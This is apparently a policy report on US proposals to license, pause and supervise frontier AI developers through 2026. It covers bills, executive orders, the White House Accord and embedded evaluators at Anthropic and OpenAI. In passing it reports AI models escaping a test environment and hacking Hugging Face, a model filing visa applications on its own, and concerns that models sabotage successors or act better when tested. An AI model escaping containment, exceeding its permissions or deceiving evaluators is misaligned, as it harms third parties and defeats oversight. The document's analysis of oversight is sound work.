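Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a licensing system in 2023. According to the Office of Sen. Blumenthal, companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, they would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing their data and reporting incidents. The body could audit the companies and work with other enforcers.

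A complete system would have roughly these steps:

1. The law defines which models it covers, and their developers register.
2. The developer submits evidence, such as test results, its safeguards against misuse and its protection of the weights.
3. An agency approves the model, refuses it or attaches conditions, preferably by a fixed deadline.
4. The developer reports incidents and major changes, and the agency can suspend the license.
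5. A developer that disagrees with a decision can ask for a hearing and then go to court.

The law could require a company to get permission before it trains a model, uses it internally or releases it to the public. A license to train would give the government more control over pace than a license to release. It would let officials stop a dangerous model from being built, whereas a model awaiting release may already have spent months helping the company build the next one. But officials would have weaker evidence, because they would be judging a plan instead of testing a finished model.

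### What should trigger the rules

A law can identify risky models by the compute used to train them, their measured capabilities, the size of their developer or the harm they might cause. The most detailed bill in Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), uses compute, developer size and expected harm. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026.

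The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. 100,000 H100 chips would take about a month to do that much computation. Compute is a convenient trigger because developers can estimate it before training starts, but better methods produce more capable models with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. The bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so they could not extend the rules to these smaller models. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter state bill, in 2024, he similarly warned that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

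A trigger based on measured capability is closer to what people worry about, but nobody can test a model before it exists, so officials couldn't use it to decide whether a training run may begin. The result also depends on which tests officials choose, as the conflicting estimates of Kimi K3's lag showed. If a rule applied only to models "significantly" better than the last one, companies would have a reason to improve their models in many small steps.

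Rules based on company size are easy to check and spare small firms. Under the FRONTIER Act, a "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Because a company must meet both thresholds, one that spent billions on a model for its own research and sold nothing would escape the stricter duties, even though it might be the hardest kind for outsiders to observe.

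Regulators ultimately care about expected harm, which is also the hardest thing to estimate. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model does this by helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight or evading control.

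Under the bill, a developer's safety measures are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could permit a lot of danger. If officials valued a life at $10 million, a one-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths would count as a $10 billion cost, and a model expected to bring $20 billion in benefits could pass.

### The proposals

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. *Reason* (2025) reports that developers would have to submit information about advanced models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could threaten everyone, considers the bill a good first step. But MIRI objects in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that developers would not have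 to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. Daniel Ho of Stanford University thinks that testing before deployment "is not enough" and that lawmakers should add incident reporting, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026. The draft would have blocked some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed it (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The sponsors then introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

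#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would not require developers to get permission to train or release a model. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks. Large ones would also have to publish and follow a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit. Very large ones would have to retain an independent evaluator licensed by the government.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's release, internal use or further development if the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes. A suspension order would normally extend to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so the company could not get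 around it by distillation.

If the bill passed, federal officials would have no other way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would probably find it harder to justify another order like June's on those grounds.

#### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

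Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the companies they assessed. If they found such a risk, they would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model. No other agency could suspend the model's development, release or internal use, as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) explains.

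Much of the criticism concerned the court process. The draft's harm thresholds are nearly the same as the FRONTIER Act's, and its 72-hour deadline resembles that bill's limit for licensed evaluators. But the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, also objects that evaluators could certify themselves, but he prefers the draft to the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research.

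#### Amodei's November principles

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei outlined legislation that went further than his company's draft. Lifland (2026) quotes the proposals at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would do so through a "well-defined administrative process" meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

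Under the speed limit, a company that finished a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without human understanding or involvement. He accepts that AI already helps with ordinary research tasks, such as writing code to filter data.

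#### Broader and narrower bills

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would go much further, banning superintelligence and pausing advanced development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Developers who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, according to TechSpot. Senator Ted Cruz has been working with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune on a narrower bill about biological and nuclear threats, as Semafor reported in September.

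| Proposal | Is permission needed first? | Who could block a model? | What could they block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Yes | Energy Department | Release |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Secretary of Commerce | Development, internal use and release |
| Anthropic's draft | No | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Release and use |
| Amodei's principles | No, but companies must wait before using a new model for AI research | The government, through an administrative process | Training, internal use and release |

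### One model under two sets of rules

Suppose a very large developer has a new model ready for release on 1 March. That day its evaluator finishes an assessment and concludes that the model could soon help someone build a biological weapon. The company disagrees and wants to go ahead.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce by 4 March. The Secretary could issue a provisional order the next day. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it.

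The company would have until 15 March to ask for a hearing. If it asked on the last day, the Secretary would have until 14 April to decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The provisional order would expire by 19 April unless a final order replaced it. A final order issued on 15 April would last until 14 July, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time based on new findings. The company could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it.

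Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would also have to report by 4 March. Commerce would then need to prepare its own case and take it to a judge. The company could release the model unless the judge stopped it, and a release of open weights would be permanent.

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft allow the government to stop the model, but the FRONTIER Act lets it block the model before the dispute is resolved, while Anthropic's draft requires it to win in court first. Neither would have delayed the release if the evaluator had found nothing alarming.

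Amodei's waiting period would apply even to a model that passed every test. The company could sell the model on 1 March but could not use it to improve future frontier models until 30 April at the earliest, or 30 May if the wait was 90 days.

### Which proposals would change the pace

Of the proposals short of a pause, only the waiting period would routinely slow frontier companies. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power could stop a particular developer's work for months, but officials could not use it to slow the whole industry because each order would have to name a developer and a model and explain the imminent danger. The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill would mostly affect release dates. It could slow development indirectly if companies earned less from delayed models and bought fewer chips.

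How much the waiting period would slow research depends on how far the older models fall behind. METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a model from 60 days ago would have a horizon about two thirds as long as the newest model's, and a model from 90 days ago would have one a little over half as long. Researchers could keep working with these weaker models.

Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are the middle of wide ranges. They assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, so developers could not avoid it by advancing in small steps.

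*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and reaches a similar result for superintelligence. The agreement adds little confidence because Lifland's group built that model. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra "year or two" he hoped for in September.

Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait, which Amodei said could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). Lifland thinks that keeping this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic also postponed a pre-training run by six weeks while continuing other research. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three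 days, because the company can use the time to improve its existing models and methods. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

Lifland would prefer a longer wait and a limit on the compute that companies use for AI research. The compute limit would not require officials to judge how dangerous each model is, and it would be closer to the steady limit that did well in Gan's simulations of a country slowing down alone. The most important part of Amodei's waiting period may be the agency's power to extend it. A fixed 60-day wait would slow companies modestly, but an agency that could extend it to a year would have real control over how fast American companies advance.

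### State laws and federal preemption

States can regulate AI too, unless Congress stops them. California matters most because several leading developers are based there. Its SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, describe their risk assessments when they release a model and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. California can fine developers that break these rules, but developers don't need the state's permission to train or release a model, so the law has little direct effect on pace. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 deal with similar risks.

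A state could go further by requiring a license for training. If California did this, it could slow several of the world's leading developers without help from Washington. Federal preemption (overriding state law) would remove this option.

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws for ten years without passing federal rules to replace them. The Senate rejected the plan 99 to 1. The FRONTIER Act would combine federal rules with a narrower ban on state laws. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reporting. States could still protect minors, enforce general laws and regulate how people use AI. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, prefers uniform standards to a patchwork of fifty state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte.

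Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than it is today. The draft also would not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, said that a law that preempts many state safety laws should at least be able to evolve.

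After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. In November, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If states keep this power, companies may have to follow several sets of rules. But if Congress passes a weak law, the states may be the only governments able to strengthen it quickly.

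### Objections to licensing and blocking powers

Axios reported in December that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term that usually means leading companies shape rules to suit themselves and burden their competitors. Licensing raises this concern seriously because a company worth a trillion dollars can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than a startup can. The FRONTIER Act limits the problem by reserving its most expensive duties for companies that have spent at least $10 billion. The waiting period would also place the greatest burden on companies with the best models, including Anthropic.

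Companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. Anthropic's October draft is better evidence of this than of a plan to shut out competitors. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic is "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried that the government can't enforce rules against everyone. In his November essay, Amodei supported an administrative blocking power, which suggests that the company's position has since changed. Congress should still judge the eventual text rather than the essay.

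#### Political favoritism

The June order and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon give the company reason to fear the government's discretion. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, could issue an emergency order even if the department's head of AI security disagreed. Courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A company could therefore lose the use of a model for up to 45 days before a judge reviewed the order, two and a half times as long as the public went without Fable 5.

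The bill has some protections. The Secretary would have to describe the danger, tell Congress within three days and publish any final order, and could not keep issuing provisional orders on the same facts. Requiring a judge's approval, as Anthropic proposed, would give companies more protection but could leave a dangerous model available while the judge decides. A reasonable compromise would let officials block a model for a few days and require a judge to approve anything longer. An independent licensing body, like the one Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023, could also make favoritism less likely if the president could not easily dismiss its members.

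#### Delay and high thresholds

Any delay postpones useful products as well as dangerous ones, and it might give China time to catch up. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would cause a delay of at most about five months, while the AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. The lead would probably shrink by less than five months, because Chinese developers would also have less to learn from. Fixed deadlines would limit the damage from slow officials, but if a missed deadline meant automatic approval, an understaffed agency would approve models it hadn't examined.

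Other critics think the rules would let the government intervene only when it was too late. TechSpot mocked the thresholds for excluding $999 million in damage and 49 deaths. That is a little unfair, since the thresholds apply to harm a model might cause, so the government could act before any damage occurred. High thresholds also make it harder for officials to invent a pretext for intervening, and existing liability law can deal with smaller harms.

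The requirement that the danger be imminent seems a bigger obstacle. The models that broke into Hugging Face had already escaped their test environment, but a regulator would still have had to show that they posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The gradual loss of control that worries Amodei might not look imminent until it was too late to stop. Lifland expects arguments over such judgments whatever the law says, because the science of risk assessment is undeveloped. He still thinks the government should have the power to block training, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

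#### Training abroad

The FRONTIER Act would make it difficult for an American developer to avoid a license by training its models in another country, because the Act covers companies that operate in interstate or foreign commerce, wherever their chips are. An emergency order would also bind the developer's affiliates and any successor, so moving the project to a foreign subsidiary would not help. A foreign company that did business in the United States would risk penalties there. But a Chinese developer with no American business could ignore the order, and Americans could still download its weights.

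## Government and outside supervision of AI companies

An agency can block a dangerous model only if it finds out about the model in time. With licensing alone, officials would know only what a company submits, usually shortly before a release. Supervision means someone outside the company also monitors it between submissions and can see what it is training, how it uses unreleased models and whether its safeguards work.

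Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders learn too little from a finished model. It points out that some of the worst accidents could happen while a company is still using a model internally, for example if the model sabotaged the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. And a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Apollo is paid for this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the break-in at Hugging Face supports it, because OpenAI's models did the damage during testing, well before a final check would have taken place.

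A supervisor might also hear warnings that would otherwise stay inside the company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump signed the government's main plan for looking at models before release on 2 June, after postponing a nearly identical draft in late May, as Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that works like this:

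1. The government develops classified tests of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and sets a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on exceeds the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects sensitive government networks, makes the decision. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
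3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure before everyone else gets it.

All of this is voluntary. The order states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. That clause only prevents officials from basing a licensing requirement on this section, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to require a license for foreign users of Anthropic's best models.

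The process would have little direct effect on the pace of development. A company that planned to give partners a model on 1 July could give the government access on 1 June and keep to its schedule, as long as the model was ready by then. Even if the company delayed its release, it could still use the model for its own research. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the process, although it would matter more for the arrival of AGI.

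Companies may feel they have little choice but to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, find no penalty for staying out but warn that a company that does so might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to federal security resources. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, thinks a voluntary process tends to become expected once most of the industry has joined. It also notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model exceeds the threshold, because the criteria are secret and the public had no chance to comment on them.

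### What each agency does

The order spreads the work across several departments.

| Agency | Main task |
|---|---|
| NSA | Decides which models are covered frontier models |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Directs the defense of civilian government systems and helps bodies such as rural hospitals get AI security tools |
| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse where agencies and companies find software flaws and coordinate repairs |
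| Commerce, through its standards institute | Advises on the tests and the voluntary process |
| Justice Department | Gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers |

The order doesn't mention CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, nor does it list Commerce among those the NSA's director must consult about a particular model. That puts an intelligence agency ahead of the civilian testers, which makes some sense for hacking, where the NSA has the most expertise and secrets to protect, but less for judging how quickly a company's research is advancing.

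CAISI has its own voluntary agreements with developers. In spring 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. Its predecessor had signed similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. On the day it signed with CAISI, Microsoft also signed a deliberately broader agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute. Levi and colleagues consider the British government's role in testing more institutionalized than the American one, though it too depends on the companies' consent.

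The agencies had until 1 August to design the tests and the voluntary process. Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't easily tell how many models the NSA has examined or what it found. Before the deadline, OpenAI limited the release of its next models at the government's request, which is the clearest public sign of cooperation.

Since then, the most visible activity has come from a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after the administration's new name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its first action was to tell AI companies to report any rogue behavior by their models and fix it immediately. This followed an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force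 starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior defense official, will build a system for companies to send early warnings of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it until about 12 February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) writes in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

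Incident reports are useful but give officials a partial view. Officials learn that something went wrong only if the company noticed it and recognized it as serious. A company whose research was speeding up smoothly would have nothing to report.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a short agreement on how the companies should supervise themselves. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although they own a large share of the computing power that leading developers rent.

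Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they follow human intentions, during both training and deployment. They should also keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
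- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

This is close to how large companies check their finances, and it is broader than the June order because it covers training as well as release. But the agreement does not limit what a company may train or how quickly. Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei called it only "a start".

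The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the signatories and the White House published a schedule. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the commitments:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
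| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a board committee meeting to review compliance, if possible |

The last commitment is especially weak because the White House says only that companies "will aim to" hold the meeting, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, agree on a narrow scope and still meet the hiring deadline.

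A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the Accord, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Trump calls the agreement "morally binding", and the signatories accepted that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense. For now, a company that misses a date would probably face embarrassment and an annoyed White House, which could matter if it wants government contracts or export licenses. A company that falsely claimed to have complied would run a greater legal risk, because consumer protection and securities laws can punish misleading statements even when the promise was voluntary.

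### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some companies have gone further than the Accord requires by hosting embedded evaluators, the outside assessors in the first step of Amodei's plan. These arrangements grew out of looser ones. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published.

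#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced better terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to cut certain sensitive information.

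Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and share their conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, though both have less access and more limited rights to publish than METR. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not own shares in, or depend financially on, a company they assess. Accenture meets that standard less clearly than METR does, because it partners with Anthropic to sell Claude to businesses.

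METR's first reports under the new terms disagreed with Anthropic on one important point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR relied on a private version of Anthropic's report and a lot of other unpublished data, so readers of the public version would have had little basis for that judgment.

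Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from METR's companion study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research before the study was published. METR could still give its overall conclusions, disclose the cuts and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know that the published evidence is incomplete, but they can't check the parts that mattered most.

#### Four organizations at OpenAI

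OpenAI followed on 16 November with a pilot program involving Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The rules also cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and ways to settle disputes.

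Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will look for such attempts during training, testing and internal use, and ask whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice them. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's internal tests catch behavior such as deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.

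In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. OpenAI's pilot program appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of organizations but agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the earlier pledge. The Accord calls only for an outside auditor or evaluator, so a company can satisfy it with far less access than Altman offered.

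### How far the comparison with bank examiners holds

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large American banks. Both spend long enough in a company to learn how it really operates and can ask about decisions while the company is making them, but their legal positions are very different.

| | Bank examiner | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Federal law | The company's agreement |
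| Power to question people under oath | Yes | No |
| If the company obstructs them | Obstruction is a federal crime | They can complain publicly or leave |
| If they find a serious problem | Their agency can order changes, impose fines and remove executives | They can tell the company and publish a report |
| Who sees the findings | Mostly the bank and its regulators | The public, after any redactions |

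The blogger SE Gyges considers the comparison badly misleading. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few people, lacks real independence and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if it were held to the legal standard of independence for financial auditors.

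The criticism about authority seems right. Under its October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but METR still has access only at Anthropic's invitation. If METR decided that a training run was too dangerous, it could not stop the run. At most it could embarrass the company, which would work better on a company that had built its reputation on safety.

Gyges goes further and suspects the arrangement is an attempt to evade oversight. METR's published disagreement over the early-warning threshold is some evidence against that. Weak supervision could still do harm if Congress treated it as a substitute for legal oversight. But Amodei's November proposals would add government powers to the evaluators' work.

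Legal powers don't guarantee good supervision, either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had seen many of the problems and had the authority to act, but moved too slowly. AI supervisors would have less time to act if capabilities keep advancing at their present rate.

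The government could usefully copy the confidentiality of bank supervision. Banks show examiners things they would never publish, because the law keeps examiners' findings secret. METR, by contrast, has to negotiate over every commercially sensitive fact it wants to publish. A government examiner could read the unredacted evidence and act on it without publishing anything, although the public would then have to trust the government's judgment. Confidential government access and published outside reports would together cover more than either does alone.

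### The December cryptography findings

The companies sometimes give the government important information without a legal order. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, according to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, and both companies now plan to adopt those standards earlier than they had intended, in the first half of 2027.

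The government had time to act before the announcement. On 2 December, the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). American officials also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed the discovery was new and valid. On 3 December, the White House said officials and the six Accord companies agreed that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post.

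Voluntary cooperation worked well in this case. The companies had good reasons to cooperate, since they depend on the same cryptography as everyone else and would have faced great anger if criminals had found the flaws first. Neither the June order nor the Accord required them to disclose the findings, so they decided what to tell officials and when.

A company would have less reason to tell officials that its research had doubled in speed. That information helps competitors and might invite regulation, and withholding it causes no immediate damage that anyone could trace to the company. The cryptography case is therefore good evidence that officials will hear about urgent security threats, but only weak evidence that companies will tell them how fast research is moving.

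It also shows that AI companies' internal capabilities can be far more advanced than the public knows. Two companies made the discovery separately, so a third with comparable models might have made it too, and officials would not necessarily know.

### Whether the government has the staff

The government can test individual models, as CAISI showed with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, and the NSA has many hacking specialists. But in April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* still described government testing as broken, and CAISI was about to get another new director.

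Continuous supervision requires different skills. A supervisor has to understand how training works, follow thousands of experiments and notice when an important one is missing from the company's account. Neither the June order nor the Accord places a government employee inside a company to do this.

The number of people needed is small by government standards. Teams of six, like METR's at Anthropic, at each of the six Accord companies would total 36 people. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, employed more than 3,000 people in 2024. The harder problem is finding enough people with the right expertise who will pass a security check and accept a government salary when AI companies pay many times more. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says in the EconoTimes article that access is of limited use without expert evaluators and tests that others can repeat.

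Nonprofits have the same difficulty. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it easier to compare the two companies but means that much of what outsiders know about them depends on one small organization. If all six signatories look for competent auditors before the end of December, some may have to settle for general consulting firms. The government could therefore start supervising a few developers fairly soon if Congress gave it the authority and let it pay competitive salaries. For now, it has to rely on the companies and the evaluators they choose.

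### What supervision could reveal about pace

A supervisor with good access to a company's computer records could see how much compute goes to research, training and serving customers, and which models the company's researchers use. These things determine how fast the company is moving. The supervisor could therefore check Amodei's proposed waiting period by looking at whether staff had used a new model to improve its successor before the 60 or 90 days were up. A cap on research compute would be even easier to check, because chips and electricity are easier to trace than ideas.

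Measuring the speed of progress is harder. Even with inside access, METR could only estimate that a year at Anthropic could bring between about 16 months and three years of progress at the old pace. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about how to put it together. Better access would therefore not remove the uncertainty, and officials acting on such estimates would have to accept wide margins of error.

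The estimate also covers only one company. OpenAI describes its pilot as an assessment of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, which doesn't obviously include the speed of its research. A report on the models in use at the start of an assignment could also be badly out of date by the time the public reads it. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow by about 30% during Transluce's six-week assignment and more than double during Apollo's four-month one.

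Supervisors would also struggle to judge how important an idea is before anyone had tried it at scale. A new training method might exist only as a few pages of notes and a small experiment, but could later save more compute than a new data center provides.

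## Securing model weights and research secrets

Notes like these would also be easy to steal. A finished model's weights are harder to steal, but a thief who got them could skip the training that export controls are supposed to prevent. American control over the pace of AI therefore lasts only as long as American companies can keep their models and methods secret.

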